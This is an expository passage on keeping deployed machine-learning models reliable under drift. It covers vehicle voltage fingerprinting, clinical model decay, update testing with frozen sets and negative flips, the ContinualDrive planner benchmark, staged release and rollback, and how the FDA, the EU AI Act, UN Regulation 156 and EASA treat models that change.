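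The updated version retrained on 16 recent messages per unit when its confidence in that unit fell below 80%. To limit poisoning, Kneib and colleagues update the model only with messages it identifies with high confidence. This works for gradual change, but after the repair no message from the affected units qualified. In that case they rely on cryptographically authenticated messages or an update in a workshop. Authenticating every message would roughly double the traffic and overload the network, but authenticating 16 messages from each of the six units would add only about 2 percentage points to the load for one second.

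The 99.74% detection rate shows that the updated model can handle drift, but not that it can resist poisoning, because the simulated attackers sent messages under false identifiers and did not try to influence the updates. The confidence filter uses the adapting model to select its own training data, so it becomes less reliable if the model has already adapted wrongly. Training on authenticated messages avoids this weakness because their labels do not depend on the fingerprint.

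An earlier system, *Viden* (2017), also updates its fingerprints continuously. According to Kneib and colleagues, it stops learning when it detects an attack and handles abrupt changes by adjusting all units' profiles together. They found that units change by different amounts. In one winter recording, the steady voltage shifted by at most 0.6% for four units but by up to 2.4% for another, so a shared adjustment could produce wrong fingerprints.

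The units' voltages tended to move in the same direction, with an average correlation of 87%. A fingerprint that moves while the others stay still is therefore worth inspecting, although a repair to that unit could have the same effect. Measuring at a second point provides another check. A signal travels a different distance to each point, so its voltage differs between them in a way that depends on where the sender is connected. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) uses this difference. When Kneib and colleagues compared two points in the Fiat, the model in the boot missed two altered messages that the model at the diagnostic port caught.

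The most direct test for poisoning is to regularly score the current model on authenticated messages it has never trained on. A team can also require human approval before a fingerprint moves more than a set distance from its last trusted version.

Continuous adaptation may not always be necessary. A fixed model trained on messages drawn at random from the whole summer and winter dataset did even better than the updated one. The fixed model had an unfair advantage because its training data included messages recorded after the repair. Still, the result suggests that a manufacturer could collect trusted data across a full year and adapt the model only after repairs, which would give an intruder fewer opportunities.

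### The silent errors of a model that never changes

A frozen model cannot learn from sensor faults, altered labels or poisoned data, and it cannot forget a rare rhythm, but its errors can grow as conditions change. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) describe how old training data can substantially reduce the performance of clinical models and how updates can introduce new risks.

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt two commercial sepsis models from their published lists of inputs and tested them on later hospital records. Models using one list lost 0.08 to 0.20 in AUROC, while those using the other, more stable list lost 0.02 to 0.05. A switch to new diagnosis codes in 2015 caused much of the larger loss, and retraining without the codes reduced the drop by 0.15. Choosing inputs that rarely change can therefore make a deployed model safer without adapting it.

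Losses can also build up over years. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), eight-year-old suicide-risk models built with two existing methods had an AUROC more than 17% lower than newly trained ones. The paper's method, designed to withstand drift, limited the loss to 7.65%.

A frozen model's routine metrics can be just as misleading as an adapting model's. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and then simulated six years of use. The model's AUROC rose from 0.860 on the training data to an average of 0.875 in later years, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need also rose, from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 understates the model's initial error because it comes from the training data, but an error of more than seven beds still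 matters to a hospital. With retraining every six months, AUROC averaged 0.893.

Whether to update a model or freeze it depends partly on how strongly its predictions affect its own labels. In the intensive-care simulation by Adam and colleagues, yearly updates clearly beat a frozen model when predictions did not change the outcomes, but the frozen model did better when false predictions of death came true. A voltage-fingerprint alarm does not change the voltage, so updating with authenticated data carries little risk of feedback. A deterioration alarm, however, can change the patient's outcome within hours, so its updates need corrected labels.

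Running a frozen copy beside the adapting model can expose some errors that would go unnoticed with either one alone. For the part that warms by 0.1 °C a day, the frozen model raises an alarm on day 50, but the adapting one never does. After a repair that improves a motor's cooling, the adapting model can detect overheating that the frozen one misses. An engineer should investigate such disagreements before deciding which model is right. The comparison helps less with label feedback, because a team that scores both models on the same altered records may choose the wrong one.

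## Testing, releasing and reversing an update

A frozen copy of the deployed version, which can expose errors in an adapting model, is also the yardstick for any proposed update. Engineers can put each update through six steps:

1. Freeze a labelled test set that covers every season and every rare condition that matters.
2. Score the update and the deployed version on the same data.
3. Count the cases that the deployed version gets right and the update gets wrong.
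4. Run the update in parallel on live data, without letting its output reach anyone.
5. Release it to a small share of wearers or vehicles, then to more.
6. Keep the deployed version, with everything it depends on, ready to restore.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same order of steps for systems that control equipment. It adds simulator stress tests before the parallel run and allows full release only after the team has tested the rollback.

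### A frozen test set

The team should finalise the test set before training the update and never train on it. Its recordings should come from people or vehicles that do not appear in the training data. For a road-grip model, the team can sort the test recordings into a grid of seasons against conditions such as ice, standing water and worn tyres. If a cell is empty, the team has no evidence about that combination.

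*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of simulated collision scenarios for testing driverless cars. Waymo runs each candidate release through the scenarios and scores it on collisions and serious injuries. Waymo then checks coverage by listing which scenarios it carried over from earlier releases and which are new.

The number of independent events limits what a test can show. If a model detects a share p of n events, the 95% margin of error is roughly

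margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Faults in the test set | Margin around a measured sensitivity of 90% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 800 | ±2.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many events. A set of 200 faults spread evenly over four seasons has only 50 per season, so a measured winter sensitivity of 90% is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 79% to 96%. Fifty windows from three patients provide far less information than 50 independent events.

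Testing repeated updates on the same set also makes a false approval more likely. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than the original. If the tests were independent, ten such updates would have about a 40% chance of at least one false approval. Developers also learn from each result which kinds of update tend to pass. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit what developers learn by telling them only whether an update passed.

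Even then, each pass or fail can change what the developer proposes next, so there are 1,023 possible proposals over ten rounds. A standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among all of them, which leaves about 0.005% for each and blocks many good updates. Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead reassign an approved update's share of the 5% to later tests. In the extreme case, a developer who expects every update to pass can test each one at the full 5%, but must stop after a single failure. Their methods also account for how similar successive updates are. In their experiments, the methods controlled false approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier corrections.

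### The same data for both versions

After permanent drift a frozen set partly goes out of date, so the team needs recent test data as well. A higher score on new data may then mean only that the new data are easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate the two effects:

learning = new version on new data − old version on new data

potential = old version on old data − old version on new data

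Subtracting potential from learning gives the change in the reported score. Suppose that score rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If the old version also scores 0.80 on the new data, learning is 0 and potential is −0.20, so the update did not improve the model's score on that data. In one simulation with X-ray images, the model scored highest at the step where potential was lowest, which suggests that the high score came more from an easier test set than from a better model.

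Burgon and colleagues' third measure, retention, averages the new version's scores on all earlier test sets, giving older sets less weight. The default weights suit gradual permanent change but not seasonal change. With quarterly updates, the retention score of a version released in spring would give 46% of the weight to last winter's test set and only 17% to last summer's, although summer comes next. Burgon and colleagues allow other weights, and equal weights for the four seasons would be better here.

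### Cases that used to pass and now fail

Two versions with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose both classify 9,500 of 10,000 windows correctly, but the update corrects 300 old errors and makes 300 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and defines

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

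Here the negative flip rate is 3%, though accuracy has not changed. The 300 affected windows may belong to wearers who had relied on the monitor for years. They may also include windows that the old model classified correctly and confidently, since *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes such predictions becoming wrong after an update.

Some flips happen without any change in the data. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports earlier work that found flips on a significant number of cases between two models that differed only in their random starting weights. A team can measure this background rate by training the update twice with different random seeds and counting the flips between the two resulting models.

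Counting flips also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 200 faults, an update misses 10 that the deployed version caught and catches 4 that it missed. Sensitivity has fallen by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Testing the versions on two separate sets of 200 faults would give a margin of nearly 6 points. The 3-point loss could still be due to chance, but an engineer can examine the ten lost faults individually. If eight of them happened in frost, the update has a seasonal problem that the average doesn't show.

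### ContinualDrive: two planners and 24 runs

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContinualDrive, a benchmark that tests updates around the deployed version. It covers driving planners, which use a list of nearby road users, a map and a route to choose a self-driving car's path. The team updated each of two existing designs, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of driving scenarios in turn, such as following another car or waiting for pedestrians. The training data contained 413,939 samples from real driving logs.

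The researchers updated each planner in four ways: full fine-tuning, adapters alone, adapters with replay, and adapters with a form of gradient projection. They ran every combination twice in one task order, with different random seeds, and once in the reverse order, for 24 core runs.

The planner was tested in open loop and in closed loop. In the open-loop test, it proposes a path from a recorded situation, and the software measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In the closed-loop test, it drives a simulated car for 20 seconds, so a small error changes where the next plan starts. A closed-loop score summarises driving quality. The car passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and makes enough progress.

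The table gives closed-loop results for one run of each method on 56 scenarios from the seven groups.

| Version | PlanTF score | PlanTF passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Diffusion Planner passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.528 | (32 passes) | 0.823 | (48 passes) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
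| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

No update method measurably beat the deployed version in closed loop. The two small gains for Diffusion Planner are well within the margin of error. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, those two versions scored 0.820 and 0.829, compared with 0.851 for the deployed version. Every other final version from these eight runs also scored lower than the deployed version on that set.

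PlanTF's open-loop error improved in 6 of the 12 runs, even though its closed-loop score fell in all 12. With replay, for example, the average distance from the human driver's path shrank from 3.56 to 3.03 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. A team that released any update with a lower open-loop error would have approved six worse planners. Open-loop error did reveal the collapses, such as that of the adapter-only Diffusion Planner, so it works as a first filter that takes little compute.

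Tests on recorded data are also weak evidence of how well a sensor model will work if its output changes its later inputs, as a battery forecast can. They are better evidence for a heart-rhythm classifier.

### Why backward transfer missed the loss

Backward transfer did not show PlanTF's decline either. Li and colleagues use an identity that explains why:

final change = change when just learned + (6/7) × backward transfer

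This is the earlier formula for the final average, applied to seven tasks, with both changes measured from the deployed version's scores. Backward transfer is an average over six groups, because no training follows the last group, so multiplying it by 6/7 converts it to an average over seven.

Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the closed-loop score had already fallen by an average of 0.130 right after each group was learned. Backward transfer averaged −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.096 to +0.086, so it showed no detectable forgetting. The identity gives −0.130 + (6/7) × (−0.007) = −0.136, which matches the measured final change of −0.135 apart from rounding. Backward transfer measures only changes after each group is learned, so it excludes nearly all of the loss.

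The average also hid many changes in individual scenarios. Between the time they learned each earlier group and the end of training, the 12 runs lost 116 passes and gained 117. Compared with the deployed version, they lost 146 and gained 56. PlanTF had passed 32 scenarios before the updates, so the 12 runs had 384 passes to lose in total, and they lost 38% of them. Some of these changes are background variation, since two seeds of the same method disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

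Task order also affected the adapter-only Diffusion Planner's final score. Training on the "stationary" group caused most of its loss in performance. When that group came last, the planner ended at 0.318. When it came first, later updates recovered much of the loss and the planner ended at 0.776. In either case, a company that released every intermediate version would have deployed the degraded planner, so each candidate needs its own test.

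### How far the ContinualDrive result reaches

With 56 scenarios, the closed-loop test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17, so it cannot rule out small improvements. Several extra runs with LoRA, another kind of small trainable module, scored slightly higher than the deployed version, by at most 0.022. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the lost score but did not beat the deployed version for either planner, so forgetting cannot fully explain the loss. The training recipe or the data may also contribute.

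Li and colleagues re-sorted existing logs by scenario type and tested the planners in simulation. The groups have no calendar order, so the results do not show how a planner performs in winter or with an ageing part. The planners take lists of objects as input, so the tests leave out drift in cameras and other sensors. The group names also describe the data poorly. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples carry the scenario type in the group's name, and one group's training data shows car parks, but its test data is mostly pick-up and drop-off scenes.

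An update can also help more when the deployed version has become outdated, a situation this benchmark does not simulate. Its results are better evidence about how to judge an update than about how often updates help.

### Task boundaries change measured forgetting

Unlike labelled scenario groups, a sensor stream has no natural tasks, so researchers choose the dates at which to split it. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) split the same 40 weeks of internet traffic into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, giving about 31, 9 or 6 tasks, and kept the model and training budget the same. The table shows forgetting as the average rise in squared error on earlier tasks, multiplied by 1,000. A negative value means the error fell.

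| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

Replay has the most forgetting with 9-day tasks, and fine-tuning looks harmless, but with 44-day tasks fine-tuning has by far the most forgetting. A paper that used only one of these splits could recommend for or against protection against forgetting, depending on the split.

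Part of the difference may come from scaling. The researchers divided the target values in each task by the largest value in its training data, so the errors for different task lengths are not on quite the same scale. However, the order of the methods also changes within each column, which a common scale factor could not cause. The paper does not report the variation between repeated training runs, and internet traffic may behave differently from body or engine signals.

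A team can avoid choosing dates arbitrarily by using those on which it would actually release updates, and fixing them before looking at any results. Repeating the test with every date moved by a week or two would show whether the conclusion depends on the exact dates.

### Small losses that add up

Many release rules allow a small loss in performance, because requiring a measurable improvement every time would block useful changes. If each update may lose up to 0.5 percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version, ten updates can take a monitor from 90% to 85% without breaking the rule. Adding a limit of 1 point below a fixed version, such as the first one approved, would block the third update in that series.

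Drug researchers call this effect biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next trial, and so on. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the allowed loss at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the effect for medical software. An update was allowed to lose up to 5 points of sensitivity or specificity if it improved the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated, so every two updates made both worse. In another, the proposals first improved, then repeatedly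 got worse and better again. The table shows the final sensitivity, which was almost the same as the final specificity.

| New version has to match | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| The last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The original version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

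In the first simulation, comparing each proposal only with the last version lost about 7 points. Comparing only with the original failed in the second, because a model that had improved could lose most of its gains and still pass. The policy that compared each proposal with every approved version did well in both simulations. It also limited the total number of false approvals, which made it slower to accept good updates when proposals improved quickly.

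The limits have to be realistic for the size of the test set. If 7% of faults switch between detected and missed, as in the example with 14 flips in 200, measuring a difference to within 0.5 points takes almost 11,000 faults. With 200 faults, a rule that allows a 0.5-point loss would rarely catch a 1-point loss. A team with a small test set should update less often, so that fewer undetected losses accumulate.

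These simulations mostly assume that the population stays the same. After a garage replaces a sensor, an anchor fitted to the old sensor is no longer a fair standard for new readings. The team should then choose a new anchor and record why, because an anchor that is replaced whenever an update fails offers no protection against bad updates.

### A seasonal claim takes a year to test

In July, a team can test an update on last winter's recordings, but it can't yet test whether the update will work next winter. If the team updates every quarter, no version is in service for all four seasons. Evidence gathered across the seasons is then more about the update procedure than about any single version.

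Testing an update for less than a full cycle can be misleading. For example, an update that does better in a July test may be worse over the whole year. In a further simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, each model's accuracy rose and fell in a regular cycle. Every proposed update was worse on average than the approved version, but its cycle was half a period out of step with that version's, so it looked better at certain times. Even the strict policy approved some of these updates. Under that policy, sensitivity averaged 0.69 over the whole run, compared with 0.71 for never updating, and was 0.63 at the end, compared with 0.77.

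A team can test its update procedure on old recordings. With three years of data, it can train on the first year, apply the procedure on the planned dates, and score each version on the months that followed. The result covers only two winters, one of which may have been mild. A manufacturer that sells cars in both hemispheres can also collect frost data in July, and a climate chamber can reproduce cold starts, though not winter traffic.

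The team can limit its claim that the updated model works to warmer conditions until the cold months have passed. For example, a car could use the updated model above 5 °C and the deployed one below that, provided that the deployed model has worked through a winter and nothing has permanently changed since.

### Running the update in parallel

In a shadow deployment, the current and updated versions of a model both process live data, but only the current version's output has any effect. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as usually the first step in deployment. Running the update this way can reveal missing inputs, slow processing and unusual alarm rates before they affect anyone.

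Shadow deployment also reduces labelling costs. When both versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so these windows do not affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose each window has two possible answers and the versions disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 windows. If cardiologists label those 1,000 and find the update right on 620 and the deployed version right on 380, the update is 0.24 percentage points more accurate. The cardiologists still need to label a small random sample of the other windows to find errors that both versions make.

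A shadow version cannot show how people or machines would respond to its output. Two planners cannot steer the same car, so *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) runs the shadow version in a parallel simulator when a system has a single actuator. A small device such as a wearable may not have the memory for two models, but it can send some of its windows to a server that runs the update, if privacy rules allow.

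### Releasing in stages

A canary release gives the update to a small share of users first. For wearables and vehicles, it makes sense to assign each person or car to one version, so that nobody's alarms switch between versions from one minute to the next.

The early stages of a release are poor at finding rare failures. If a dangerous rhythm occurs once in 1,000 wearer-months, a release to 1,000 wearers produces about one case a month. Such a release can reveal crashes or many false alarms, but developers have to check beforehand, on the frozen test set, that the update still detects the rhythm.

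Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a precise version of the procedure. The new model receives 20% of the inputs until 300 of its predictions have labels, then all of the inputs until another 600 have labels. The software restores the old model if the new one is less accurate by a set margin, does worse than always naming the most common class, or receives corrupted inputs. To replace the old model for good, the new one must also reach

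z = (cases only the new model got right − cases only the old one got right) / √(total of both) ≥ 1

If only the new model is right in 40 cases and only the old model is right in 30, z is 1.2 and the new model stays. An update that is no better than the old model would pass this check about 16% of the time. A threshold of 1.64 would reduce that to 5%, but it would also reject more good updates.

Labels may arrive too late to stop a bad release quickly. Without labels, Sadeghian and colleagues stop a release early only if the new model often disagrees with the old one and also gives the same answer for every input while the old model's answers still vary. Disagreement alone is not enough, because after a concept shift a correct new model disagrees with the outdated one on most inputs.

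Staged release had a drawback in their experiments, which used 13 data streams, five of them partly artificial. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. When one retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, removing the staged check improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The check delays good updates as well as bad ones. On a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, the procedure reversed an update after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored below plain retraining in all 30.

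That score gives no extra weight to the rare, severe failures that staged release is meant to contain. For a safety-relevant system, the delay is usually worth accepting. Each of the two stages has to wait for its labels, so if labels take 30 days, the stages add at least two months, and an update for spring conditions may reach most users in summer. A team can prepare seasonal updates a few months early or pay for faster labels on the first group of users.

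### Restoring the old version

A rollback returns the system to the last version that worked. The quickest way to do this is to keep two complete copies of the running system and switch between them, a method called blue-green deployment in the network-traffic tutorial.

Restoring the old model's weights may not be enough to reverse an update. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the model, its input definitions and its data transformations as one unit for rollback. For the engine-temperature sensor that reads 5 degrees low, suppose the deployed version uses the raw readings with the alarm set at 95. The update adds 5 degrees to each reading and moves the alarm back to 100. If a rollback restores the alarm at 95 but leaves the correction in place, 15.9% of healthy readings will trigger false alarms instead of 2.3%. An adapting system also has to restore its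 baselines and stored examples, because the failed update may have changed them.

The next step depends on the cause. If the inputs were corrupted, retraining at once would fit the model to the same bad data, so Sadeghian and colleagues block retraining until 200 inputs in a row look clean or a long time limit expires. If the new model was simply worse, they use a shorter pause, which the software can end early if the restored model's accuracy falls sharply. On one extra test stream, the model resumed learning under this arrangement but not under a single fixed pause.

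The stored version has to fit current data, as the reset point of an adapting model does. A version last tested in summer may be a poor fallback in January, so the team should test it on recent recordings from time to time. If it no longer works, the system needs another fallback, such as a fixed temperature limit or the physics-based speed estimator that Hosseinzadeh built for the electric Chevrolet.

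## What regulators and safety standards require of models that change

A manufacturer that can test and reverse an update may still need a regulator's permission to release it. The rules depend on how the model changes. A locked model stays the same until someone replaces it. With planned releases, the manufacturer retrains the model at intervals and tests each version before anyone uses it. A model that learns while in use changes its own parameters without anyone approving each change.

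The table summarizes the main rules. Under European law, a conformity assessment is a check, before a product goes on sale, that it meets the legal requirements. UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates in road vehicles. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

| | Locked model | Planned releases | Learning while in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the United States | One authorisation | The same authorisation can cover changes described in an approved plan | Possible in principle under such a plan, within set limits |
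| Medical devices under the EU's AI Act, from August 2028 | One conformity assessment | No new assessment for changes fixed in advance | The same, with a duty to control feedback loops |
| Cars under UN Regulation No. 156 | Approved with the vehicle | The manufacturer checks whether each update affects an approved system | No separate provision |
| Aircraft under EASA's 2024 guidance | Covered | A new version is a change to the approved design | Outside the guidance |

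### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an approved device needs no supplementary application for a change that follows the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

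The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their impact, including benefits, risks and how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance recommends that a manufacturer's change plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The guidance isn't binding, but a device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can take action such as seizure or an injunction.

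### A plan for a heart-rhythm detector retrained each year

Suppose a wristband checks adults' pulse signals for atrial fibrillation, and its manufacturer wants to retrain the model every January. The plan's description of changes has to separate the changes the plan covers from those that would need a new submission.

| Proposed change | Could the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new recordings from the same sensor and the same kind of wearer | Yes |
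| Accept signals from the next version of the sensor | Yes, with tests on recordings from that version |
| Warn wearers before an episode begins | No, because this is a new claim about what the device does |
| Monitor children as well as adults | Probably not, because it changes whom the device is for |

In a similar FDA example, the plan for an intensive-care monitor allows retraining to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If retraining also lets the monitor predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new submission to add that use.

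Under the protocol, each January staff would collect recordings from all four seasons, cardiologists would label them, and the manufacturer would keep the test wearers' data away from the developers. The FDA also asks how newer data will complement or replace older data, and whether the manufacturer will remove obsolete data. For the wristband, the manufacturer could keep last winter's recordings but drop those from a discontinued sensor.

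The test must include enough people to show whether an update meets the pass mark. Suppose the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity, tested at the 5% level, and the old and new versions disagree on 4% of people with atrial fibrillation. The test then needs about 620 such people to give an update that is as sensitive as the old version an 80% chance of passing. Split evenly over four seasons, that is 155 people per season, and the margin of error for a single season would be about 2.6 points. This is more than the permitted loss, so the manufacturer would have to recruit more people or accept a looser limit for each season.

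The guidance calls for comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against small losses that add up. Manufacturers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change control plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the modified version separately.

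If the January version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. The manufacturer can repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. For a successful version, the plan would also explain how wearers learn about the update and how the manufacturer will monitor the updated version. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria for restoring the previous version, but doesn't say every plan must have them.

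The impact assessment would compare the original detector with one with only the retrained model and one with only the new sensor, then consider both changes together. The retrained model might raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases in people whose pulse signal is weak in the cold. The new sensor could reduce or worsen that problem, so assessing each change alone is not enough.

This route has already worked for at least one product. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose lung fibrosis, under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the developers checked that it was not inferior to the previous version in patient subgroups. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

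### Automatic updates under the FDA's guidance

The guidance also covers updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency says it will consider plans for these updates, but that they add complexity, and it suggests limiting what can change. The plan must state whether all devices change in the same way or each adapts to its own patient or hospital, and what local conditions justify an adaptation.

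Some boundaries are easy to test. If the wristband may adjust each wearer's alarm threshold within a fixed range, testing both ends of the range shows the worst-case sensitivity and specificity, because raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity on a given set of recordings. A network that adapts thousands of weights has no equivalent pair of settings to test. Software could instead run an acceptance test before each automatic update, but the test would need current labelled data, which most wearables lack.

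Manufacturers have mostly avoided this problem. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, notes that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation.

### Few plans and little monitoring

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. Of these plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Because the study examined public reporting, some missing elements may exist in confidential documents.

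Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Timing probably explains part of it, because the FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024. A manufacturer that never intends to retrain its model also does not need a plan. The figure therefore shows that planned releases under this route are rare, but it does not measure how many devices need updating.

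There is less agreement about whether existing rules are enough to catch a model that is getting worse. *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), from the US medical-device trade association AdvaMed, notes that AI devices already face substantial requirements after release, including adverse event reporting. *AEGIS* counters that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because it isn't a reportable event. That objection is convincing for errors that go unnoticed. If the wristband's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, it misses 50 more of every 1,000 wearers with atrial fibrillation, most of whom have no reason to report anything.

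*From Bench to Bedside*, a paper on governing health-care AI, describes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which discusses plans for detecting data drift after release. In September 2025, the agency also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Neither the draft guidance nor the request for comments requires manufacturers to measure their models' accuracy on current patients.

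### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. A wristband that detects atrial fibrillation would normally qualify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for these products to 2 August 2028. The rules for a separate list of high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027.

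Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development, so manufacturers have little detailed guidance on how to show that a changing model complies.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The wristband's yearly retraining could qualify, much as it could under an FDA plan. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, and the EU's medical-device rules have no direct equivalent of this exemption. An update that needs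 no new assessment under the AI Act might therefore still need review under the medical-device rules.

Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must mitigate any such feedback loop. Label feedback from hospital alarms raises a similar concern. It affects yearly retraining as well as continuous learning, so a careful manufacturer would apply the same safeguards to both.

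The AI Act's requirements for medical devices may still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already give enough protection to limit some of the Act's requirements, which can include those in Article 15. A proposal by the European Commission (2025) to revise the medical-device rules would also amend the Act's list of product laws.

The transition rules give manufacturers an incentive not to update their models. A manufacturer that sells at least one unit of a detector before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that type of detector without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant design change. If yearly retraining counts as such a change, a manufacturer could avoid those rules by not retraining, even as the model's accuracy declines. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

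### Cars and aircraft

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Those laws are eventually to include requirements corresponding to the Act's Articles 8 to 15. Meanwhile, the 2026 regulation lets member states permit real-world testing of these systems if the states adopt a framework with safeguards.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires a car manufacturer to have an approved system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

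These rules suit planned releases. A manufacturer that retrains a battery model and sends it to every car can treat it like any other update, though the regulation sets no accuracy test for learned models. Learning in the car fits less well, because the regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. If each car adjusts its own battery model after every trip, there is no package to assess, and each car may soon have a different model. A manufacturer could make this easier to approve by setting fixed limits on how far the parameters can move.

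Two voluntary standards deal more directly with changing conditions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as a camera that misreads a snow-covered road. It includes monitoring vehicles in service for unforeseen hazards and responding to them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, including training data and safety during operation. Under these standards, drift can be a safety problem even when the sensor and software work as designed. Both are easier to apply to planned releases because engineers can link the safety evidence to a specific version.

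In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models trained offline and frozen at approval, so it excluded learning in flight. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include the provision on feedback loops, so later aviation rules may address continued learning without necessarily permitting it.

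### The argument over strict approval

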